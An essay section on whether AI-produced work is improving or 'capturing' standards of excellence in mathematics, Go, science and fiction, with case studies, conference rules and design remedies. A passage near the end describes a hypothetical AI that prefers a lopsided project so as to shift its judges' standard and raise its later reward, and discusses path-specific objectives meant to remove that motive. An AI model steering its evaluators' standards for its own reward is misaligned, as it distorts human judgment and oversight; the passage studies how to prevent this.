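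Resistance to AI, like acceptance of it, may reflect either improvement or capture. Mathematicians who now say that hard theorems were never the point may have thought the matter through, or they may be saying it because AI has put the best theorems out of their reach. If they would still say it after losing access to AI, that would be some evidence that they had thought it through. Similarly, a student who has seen little except AI-made proofs might prefer them less after a year with other kinds. But a taste formed over a whole education may last even if it began as an adaptation, so its persistence is only weak evidence against capture.

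The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a process that can happen without AI. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, often a number, and she adopts the simpler version in their place. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to improve her health and ends up caring about her step count. Another case would be a Go player who once cared whether a move was interesting and now looks only at its win probability. But a community can also exchange one subtle standard for another, as the imagined mathematicians did, and Nguyen's account was not designed to cover that.

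### Five questions to ask about a change

No one of these tests is enough, but together they suggest five questions that a community can ask:

- Is there an outside check, such as winning, proof or prediction?
- Would earlier masters accept the change once they had seen the reasons for it?
- Can practitioners give those reasons without citing the AI's authority?
- Does the new standard lead to further good work of several kinds?
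- Would the community have adopted it if a different producer had been dominant?

An outside check can help distinguish improvement from capture, but it has to test the thing that changed. Corfield imagines a Chinese mathematician in 1600 who has mastered the classic *Nine Chapters* and then learns Euclid's geometry from Jesuit missionaries. A modern mathematician could translate both into set theory and confirm that each proof or calculation is correct, but this would not show which was worth doing.

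A community can consult retired masters and read what dead ones wrote. Hume suggests arguing with a master who has doubts by showing him that a principle he already accepts in works he admires also applies to the new case. If he still refuses to accept it, that isn't always decisive, because masters can be stubborn. A medieval icon painter, for example, might have refused to see what Rembrandt had kept from icon painting.

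The choice of which masters to consult also matters. Suppose each generation accepts any weight on quality A within 0.05 of its own, and the weight rises by 0.04 per generation. Every generation approves of the next one's standard, and after five generations the weight has gone from 0.4 to 0.6. The first generation would have objected after two. The community should therefore consult the earliest masters whose judgments it can reconstruct, as well as the most recent.

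Asking for reasons is a less useful test now that a language model can supply fluent ones for almost any preference. Practitioners who understand a reason should be able to apply it to works no AI has judged and independently reach roughly the same verdicts as each other. If they can only repeat it, they are still relying on the AI's authority. Shared training could also produce agreement, so passing this test is weaker evidence of understanding than failing it is of reliance on the AI.

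The question about further work comes from Tao's observation that mathematics that is good in one sense tends to lead to mathematics that is good in others. To avoid Miner's easy success, the community should look for improvement in qualities that the new standard does not favour. If mathematicians give more weight to complete classifications, more classifications will follow whether or not the change was wise. It would be better evidence of improvement if those classifications also led to surprising short proofs.

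The last question is about what caused the change, while the others are mostly about the reasons for it. In the example of two qualities, the AI scored 9 on A and 5 on B. Suppose a different AI had scored 5 on A and 9 on B. If mathematicians would then have come to value B more, just as sincerely and with equally good arguments, their arguments probably didn't cause the change. This doesn't prove capture. Without Turner, painters might never have seen the sea as they did, but they still had good reasons for admiring what he showed them.

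### Go openings, AI reviewers and scientists who use AI

The answers differ a good deal between three real cases.

| Question | Go openings | AI reviewers' criteria | AI use in natural science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check? | Yes, winning | For reproducibility, but hardly for relevance | For results, but not for choice of topic |
| Would earlier masters accept it? | Mostly | Probably for reproducibility, doubtful for clarity | Unclear |
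| Reasons without the AI's authority? | Some players can give them | Yes, for part of the change | Yes, but partly about convenience |
| Further good work of several kinds? | Partly | Unknown | The evidence conflicts |
| Same change with another producer? | Mostly | Unknown | Probably not |

Go is the strongest case for improvement. Earlier masters also wanted to win, so they would have had to take seriously any engine that kept beating their favourite sequences. Engines trained without human games still arrived at familiar openings, so which engine was dominant probably mattered little at that level. The case is weaker for moves that engines rate almost equally, because another engine might have ranked them differently. Professionals probably improved their standards when they dropped losing sequences, but some of the narrowing that followed may have been based only on the engine's ranking.

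AI reviews at ICLR mentioned reproducibility more often than human reviews did, and poor clarity less often. These two changes have to be judged separately. A conference could check the first by trying to reproduce the papers that AI reviewers praised. Scientists could also defend it without mentioning AI, since a result that nobody can repeat is of little use. Nobody seems to have offered a reason for caring less about clarity. An AI may be able to read a badly written paper easily, and so need clear writing less than a human reader does. If so, this change suits the reviewer rather than the paper's readers, and is closer to capture. Nobody has yet shown that human reviewers' own standards have changed in the same way.

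The third case comes from the largest study of how AI use affects scientists' attention, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, since published in *Nature*). Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise research that used AI, from older machine learning methods to recent chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

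As a group, however, their work covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely batches of papers spread. The typical batch of AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less than the typical batch of other papers. This figure compares AI papers with other papers, though the study's abstract presents it as the amount by which AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they alone can't have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much.

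A second measure was how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. They did so 22 per cent less often when the earlier work used AI. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds" around popular topics. In a large sample of papers with a shared source, the closest pairs that did not cite each other were 77 per cent closer in subject than the closest pairs that did. Some scientists were therefore probably duplicating each other's work without knowing it.

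The narrowing seems to have been towards topics with plentiful data. Scientists' use of AI on a topic was related to the amount of available data, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. This is the best evidence in any of the three cases that activity moved towards what suited the AI. A tool that worked well with scarce data would presumably have drawn people elsewhere. Scientists can defend working where data are plentiful because they get reliable answers there, but that reason concerns what is easy to study, not what is important.

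Still, the study doesn't show capture, because it measured what scientists worked on and cited, not what they considered excellent. Scientists have always gone where their instruments worked, and relying on telescopes did not corrupt astronomy. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences, and they left out mathematics and computer science. Most of the period they cover came before generative AI. People also chose the topics and used AI as a tool, which is very different from an AI making most of the work itself. The bigger worry may be the future. According to a University of Chicago summary, James Evans, one of the researchers, has warned elsewhere that AI's efficiency could create "methodological monocultures".

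Another study, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026), suggests that papers that use AI are more creative than others. It analysed over a million papers and counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and highly cited. Papers that used AI were between 4.8 and 11.6 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth, depending on the measure, though the abstract gives a range of 5.5 to 10.2. The advantage was largest when novelty was measured by unusual combinations of cited journals, and smaller when it was measured by new phrases. Scientists who adapted an AI model to their own problem introduced more new phrases than those who used a ready-made one.

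Both studies can be right. If a hundred biologists apply the same image-recognition method to the same kind of cell, each paper may combine two distant fields while the hundred papers together cover very little. Ding and colleagues also concede that some of the unusual combinations they measure may arise automatically, since a biologist who uses computer vision has to cite work in both fields.

Their measure has another problem as a test for capture, because it counts citations as a sign of value. If scientists had come to favour AI-style work for bad reasons, they would cite it more, and it would look more creative. Ding and colleagues recognise that their results reflect the preferences of the people who evaluate science as well as any real advance. Answering the question about further good work fairly would require a measure that the suspected change could not have influenced, such as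 later experimental confirmation.

### Do canons only ever reflect power?

A sceptic would say there was never an uncaptured canon to protect. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described art and science as fields in which people compete for recognition and for the right to say what deserves it. Those who already have standing tend to define excellence in ways that preserve their standing. In *Contingencies of Value*, the literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith made a similar argument about Homer, Hume's favourite example. She argued that once schools and scholars have preserved a work for long enough, it helps to form the taste by which later readers judge it, so Homer's survival is not the result of an impersonal test.

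Mathematicians sometimes accuse one another of capture. Corfield quotes Vladimir Arnold, who complained that a "strong mafia of left-brained mathematicians" drove geometry out of mathematical education, first in France and then in most other countries. The capture Arnold alleges happened through teaching. Corfield observes that mathematicians who make such complaints unmask only other people's work.

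Corfield answers the sceptic by pointing to decisions mathematicians make every day. Referees reject correct papers because they are dull, and committees give prizes to some young mathematicians and not others. If reasons count in these decisions, some choices of what to value must be better than others. Philosophers who think that only proofs are rational, and that the rest is taste, have already conceded nearly everything to the sceptic. A sceptic could still reply that decisions about papers and prizes are politics, and Corfield's argument doesn't rule that out.

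Experiments support a milder scepticism. Early popularity in the Music Lab and repeated exposure in Cutting's study of paintings both affected what people liked, but neither seems to fully explain their preferences.

People can have good reasons to keep a standard even if power explains how it arose. Bourdieu and Smith give a community reason to examine who benefits from a standard, which the question about a different producer already does. They also set a more realistic baseline. Human canons would often do badly on that question too, so it is more useful to compare a new canon with the one people actually had, and to check whether AI has made a producer's position count for more. A sceptic who rejects the word "capture" could still object to a canon that happens to suit one company's product.

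### When there is no outside check

Fiction has no test of quality comparable to winning a game or proving a theorem. Suppose that after years of reading AI-made novels, editors come to prefer short chapters that each end with a small surprise. Sales would not show whether they were right, because the same novels also taught readers what to expect. Hume tells of two kinsmen who were mocked for tasting leather and iron in a wine, until the emptied cask revealed a key on a leather thong. He says their taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, only harder to prove. An editor who still prefers long, digressive chapters may also have good taste that is hard to prove, or she may just be used to them.

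The other four questions still help, though they are more useful for finding bad changes than for confirming good ones. If the editors can defend short chapters only by saying that successful books have them, they have given no reason that would impress an earlier novelist. If the new books resemble one another more every year, the preference isn't leading to good work of several kinds. And if editors in a country with a different dominant AI prefer long chapters just as sincerely, each country's dominant AI probably explains its editors' preference. Together, these answers would make a reasonable case for capture.

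Good answers from the editors would prove less. They might say that short chapters let a novelist move between many characters, and show this with novels that their predecessors loved. That is a real argument, but the AI that taught them to like short chapters may also have taught them to find it persuasive. MacIntyre thinks that, even in science, the most anyone can claim is to have the best account so far. The editors could claim this only if they had heard the case for long chapters from somebody who still knows how to write them.

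## What can communities and developers do, and at what cost?

Theoretical computer scientists have rewritten the rules of one of their main conferences because of AI. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) had about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027, each author may appear on at most five submissions, which are public and carry their authors' names. An author must also explain each paper in a video. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone cares. It wanted to keep the number of papers manageable and avoid talks by authors who can't answer basic questions.

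The STOC committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC now lists 1,665. A limit per author doesn't restrict the number of authors, although the total might have been higher without it. For 2027, ICLR limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they had never published at a major conference in its area. By the STOC committee's count, ICLR still has 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 the year before. The one-paper limit prevents the people with the least standing from submitting a second paper, however good it is.

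A higher volume of submissions affects standards partly by making selection stricter. If submissions to a conference that accepts 200 papers rose from 800 to 1,665, its acceptance rate would fall from 25 to 12 per cent. In the earlier example of a journal with a small bias, the same fall would raise the AI-assisted share of accepted papers from 35 to 37 per cent.

Hiring committees have received similar advice. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty. They want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example in a blackboard talk. Fortnow, a complexity theorist, expects other evidence to become less reliable, because people will write their AI disclosures carefully once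 careers depend on them, and AI already seems to write many recommendation letters.

The advice favours older candidates. Someone who finished ten papers before July 2026 can show all of them, while someone who started that month can show three. A theoretical model by researchers at Stanford and Cornell suggests that the test of understanding could help the newcomer. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？*, a Chinese summary by 冷眸 (2026), reports that employers in the model rely more on experience once AI makes written applications less informative. This hurts capable candidates who have no experience. In the model, a cheap extra assessment before the full one can give some of them another chance.

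### Do these rules protect a standard or change it?

| Rule | Route it mainly touches | Effect on the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Five submissions per author | Examples | Protects it, by leaving reviewers time to apply it |
| Names on submissions | Reputation | May change it, because fame can sway reviewers |
| Video explanation | Judging | Makes understanding an explicit requirement |
| Three recent works | Reputation | Protects quality against quantity |
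| Test of understanding | Judging | Gives understanding more weight |

The video rule both protects the standard and changes it. When people wrote all the proofs, a proof was good evidence that its author understood it, so nobody had to check. Now the conference has to test for that understanding. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. Reviewers could therefore reject a correct proof of a famous conjecture because none of its authors can explain it. Production quality doesn't count, and STOC will consider requests for exceptions, but the rule still puts people who explain things badly on camera at a disadvantage.

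Putting names on papers can hurt unknown authors. AI referees can mark a paper down because its authors work at a lesser-known institution, and STOC's reviewers may consult AI.

The three-paper rule is the least novel proposal. Huiberts notes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that research funders in Germany and the Netherlands, as well as Britain's national evaluation of universities, already look at only a few publications.

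None of these rules would have caught the drift in the imagined case. The mathematician who came to prefer classifications understood them well and could have made an excellent video about them. The rules also barely cover teaching, though mathematicians have begun to write guidance for it. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, describes a group of geometers' recommendations for doctoral students and their supervisors. Their central principle is that researchers should keep authority over which questions matter, but a student can follow it and still have learnt from an AI which questions seem important.

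Other mathematicians want to change the standard openly. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records that 32 mathematicians met in October and recommended moving away from giving most credit to whoever proves a result first, especially when AI could supply the argument with little work. They would give more credit for explanations, new questions and formal libraries. An open decision like this is easier to dispute than a gradual drift. Their proposal still lets AI's abilities determine what people get credit for, but the group also proposes valuing whatever increases human understanding, a principle that need not change with each new model.

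People disagree about how fast to act. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) wants committees to announce in this year's job advertisements which activities they will reward. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) thinks theorists must first work out what they want to preserve, though he considers that urgent too. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Reingold (2026) compares small adjustments to publication rules with the bargaining stage of grief. He considers some of these adjustments important but doesn't think they let the field avoid a deeper change.

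### Keeping producers, teachers and judges apart

A community could refuse to let one AI system produce, teach and judge work in the same field. In the example of papers that leave out failed attempts, a tutor and a reviewer with the same slight preference for such papers raised their share from 50 to 87 per cent. If the tutor had instead had an equally strong preference for papers that include failed attempts, the share would have stayed at 50 per cent.

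In 2026, STOC let authors request a review from a tool built on Google's Gemini but did not show these reviews to the programme committee. For 2027, the conference is exploring AI tools for authors before submission and for reviewers during evaluation. If both groups used the same tool, authors could learn what kinds of papers it rates highly before they submitted.

In October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in the effort, which will pay mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Torres points out that the companies supplying the tools are therefore helping to pay for the standards meant to govern them. Without the money, though, mathematicians might have to do this work unpaid.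 Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes an objection from the Association for Human Mathematics that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done".

Separating production from review lowers quality if one system is best at both. The best AI reviewer outperformed the best human reviewers on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, so a field that barred its leading AI producer from reviewing might miss more errors.

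Using AI judges from several developers would help if their biases differed. Suppose that each judge's bias typically has size s, and that the biases of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average bias of k judges then typically has size

s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

A panel of four AI judges with unrelated biases has half the typical bias of a single judge. If the correlation between their biases is 0.6, four judges still have 84 per cent of a single judge's bias, and a thousand have 77 per cent. The correlation may well be high, since models from three companies all pushed students' essays in the same direction. A mixed panel would still make it harder for authors to write for one judge's taste. The extra reviews would cost little, since AAAI-26 paid less than a dollar for each, but the panel would have to include systems that are worse than the best one.

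### Labelling AI work, or doing without it

Labels let people give AI work less weight. Gao and colleagues note that the European Union and China both require AI services to put machine-readable markers on their output. Research has found that labels can increase or reduce trust and engagement. STOC requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI but exempts help with grammar and clarity, so people writing in a foreign language don't have to disclose that help. The main drawback is that honest authors may face a penalty that others avoid by keeping quiet.

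Labelling a work as AI-made shows how it was produced, but may show little about where its style came from. A novelist who has never used AI to write can still learn pacing from AI novels, and her book would need no label. Labels may be more useful for measuring what share of a community's exemplars AI has made, and for helping schools that want to avoid AI work choose their reading lists.

Some mathematicians have gone further than labelling. When the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding in September, it asked members to publicly commit not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated texts. Members can also join a caucus that does not use AI in research. The association's *Members* page at one point listed 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October there were 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens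 refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). The members are a small part of the profession, and those in the caucus can still read AI theorems and learn to admire them.

A school free of AI could preserve an older taste more reliably, because it would protect beginners. In the model of turnover, 60 per cent of beginners learnt from an AI and the rest from practitioners picked at random, so the AI's standards eventually took over completely. If a tenth of all beginners instead attended a school that always taught the older standards, the AI's share would level off at about 86 per cent. The older standards' share would be about 14 per cent, more than the school's tenth, because some other beginners would learn from its graduates.

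This would disadvantage students, since pupils in the British trial did better with an AI tutor's help. People with few other sources of help would lose the most. A school could also teach the older taste so faithfully that its students never learnt to criticise it.

AI-free prizes and juries require less of people. A prize could support practitioners who keep to an older style. A jury working without AI could judge the same shortlist as a jury that uses it, and the community could see where the two disagreed. But some reviewers used AI despite the ICML ban, and a prize would give people a stronger reason to cheat. Organisers could supervise a problem-solving contest, but they could hardly supervise the writing of a novel.

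### Removing the AI's motive

Developers could try to remove an AI's incentive to change the standard. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove an agent's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world, for which it is hard to specify a good reward and which an agent could easily harm by deliberately influencing them. Their example is people's political beliefs. A community's standard of excellence also fits this description.

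The method uses a diagram of causes and effects, in which arrows run from the AI's action to the things it affects, and from those things to the AI's reward. A new theorem can raise the reward directly by being good and indirectly by changing the standard used to score later theorems. The AI can have an incentive to control the standard only if some path leads from its action through the standard to its reward. A path-specific objective leaves that path out of the calculation. It scores each action as if the standard would develop as it would have after some default action, while the rest of the world responds normally.

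In the example of two qualities, the AI's usual project and a lopsided one both scored 6.6, but the AI preferred the lopsided one because it would raise the weight on A from 0.4 to 0.5 and so benefit later projects. If the usual project is the default action, a path-specific objective scores later projects with the weight on A at 0.4 whichever project the AI chooses, so the AI no longer has a reason to prefer the lopsided one.

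Suppose the lopsided project is slightly better, with marks of 9.7 and 4.6. It scores 6.64 at the current weight, so the AI chooses it on its merits. Mathematicians admire it and the weight rises to 0.5, just as before. The new objective changed the AI's reasons for choosing a project, but the project still affects its readers in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues say that their agent may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect.

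These side effects can accumulate because the AI makes each new decision from the situation it then observes. Its next choice therefore starts from a weight of 0.5. If another excellent project moves the weight to 0.55, the AI gains more from improving A than B, so it will specialise in A, even though it never had a motive to move the weight.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right places but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people can think independently when influences reach them from many directions. A community with one dominant producer may lack such varied influences.

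The method is also hard to apply, because developers would have to know how the standard would have developed after the default action. Experiments alone can't establish this beyond a single step. To go further, developers would need a reliable causal model of how new work changes taste, and nobody has one. And the method wouldn't stop users from choosing, among several AI systems, the ones whose work happened to shift the standard.

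### Other ways to design the AI

Scoring an AI by a fixed past standard would prevent it from specialising for a weight it had helped to create, but it would also preserve old mistakes. Developers could instead keep the old standard as a second opinion. For example, today's judges might give A a weight of 0.6 and prefer the AI's work, while a frozen model of earlier judges would give A a weight of 0.4 and score the human work higher. The disagreement would give people a reason to ask which judgment was right, though it wouldn't answer that question.

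Giving an AI a short planning horizon would discourage valuable long-term work in a field like mathematics. An AI that cared only about its current paper would have no reason to plan a change in taste, though selection could still favour one. But it would also have no reason to build a tool for the next ten problems, or to explain a proof so that other people could extend it. Tao considers work that leads to more good mathematics the best kind.

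Developers could also require an AI tutor to disclose its stylistic preferences. They would have to measure these preferences by having the tutor choose between equally good works, since a model's description of its own taste may be wrong. Disclosure alone may not help much. In the experiment with tissue images, more than half of the participants noticed errors in the AI's advice, yet as a group they still picked up its bias. The decline of "delve" is more encouraging, because speakers seem to have avoided the word once they recognized it as an AI habit.

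Teaching students the standards of rival schools would probably work better than disclosure. A student could spend one year with a tutor that argues for short proofs and the next with one that argues for classifications. If the tutors' leanings were equal and opposite, the average student's weight on A could stay the same. The 30 models that each imitated a different author suggest that a developer could build tutors with convincingly different styles. But someone would have to decide which schools to include, and the AI might be bad at teaching a school whose virtues it lacks. Beginners also have to accept a standard before they can criticise it, so a tutor that presented every school at once might teach none of them well.

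### Excellent work has to be able to change standards

Banning an AI from any influence on a community's standards would solve the problem, but it would also rule out excellent work. The AI could comply only by producing work that nobody admired enough to learn from. In The Gradient, Grietzer argues that excellent mathematics improves people's grasp of the standard and creates the conditions for more excellent work. If he is right, influence on the standard is part of what makes the work good. Rembrandt, for example, would have had to paint less well to leave his contemporaries' idea of a portrait unchanged.

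This also limits path-specific objectives. An AI trained on such an objective might improve a standard by accident, but it would have no reason to try. If it noticed that mathematicians undervalued some kind of argument, it would gain nothing from using a well-chosen example to show them the argument's value, as a good teacher would.

It therefore makes more sense to preserve people's ability to resist an AI's influence than to try to eliminate the influence. That ability depends on having other strong producers and people who still practise and teach the older taste. Slowing the change could also help. In the model where human authors imitate the current standard, reducing the AI's share of the work people see delays the drift but doesn't stop it, so people would have to use the extra time to argue about the standard. Reducing that share can also exclude good work. For example, a lecturer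 who limited AI-made examples to a tenth of her course would sometimes have to leave out the best proof.

### Should communities do nothing?

The case for doing nothing is fairly strong. Rules immediately disadvantage identifiable people, such as a new author who can't submit a second paper to ICLR, while there is little direct evidence that AI has changed how practitioners judge quality. The senior people who write the rules did well under the old standards and may be protecting their own position. A developer might replace a model before a committee finished discussing the model's preferences. The old standards may not deserve protection either. Fortnow asks why it took AI to make his field put quality over quantity.

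A community that does nothing leaves the decision about its standards to whoever chooses the default tutor or reviewer. A conference can drop a submission limit next year, but a taste is hard to restore once the last people who held it have retired. This favours cheap, reversible measures, such as recording ratings of anchor items or supporting a small voluntary school, over general bans. It is also a reason to start soon, while most referees and teachers are people who learnt their standards before AI could prove important theorems.

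Communities also need to find out which measures work. STOC calls its new rules experiments and plans to keep the ones that help. But it introduced them all at once and for everyone, so it will struggle to tell which rule had which effect. Next time it could send a random tenth of its papers to two committees, as NeurIPS has done, and let only one committee see the videos.
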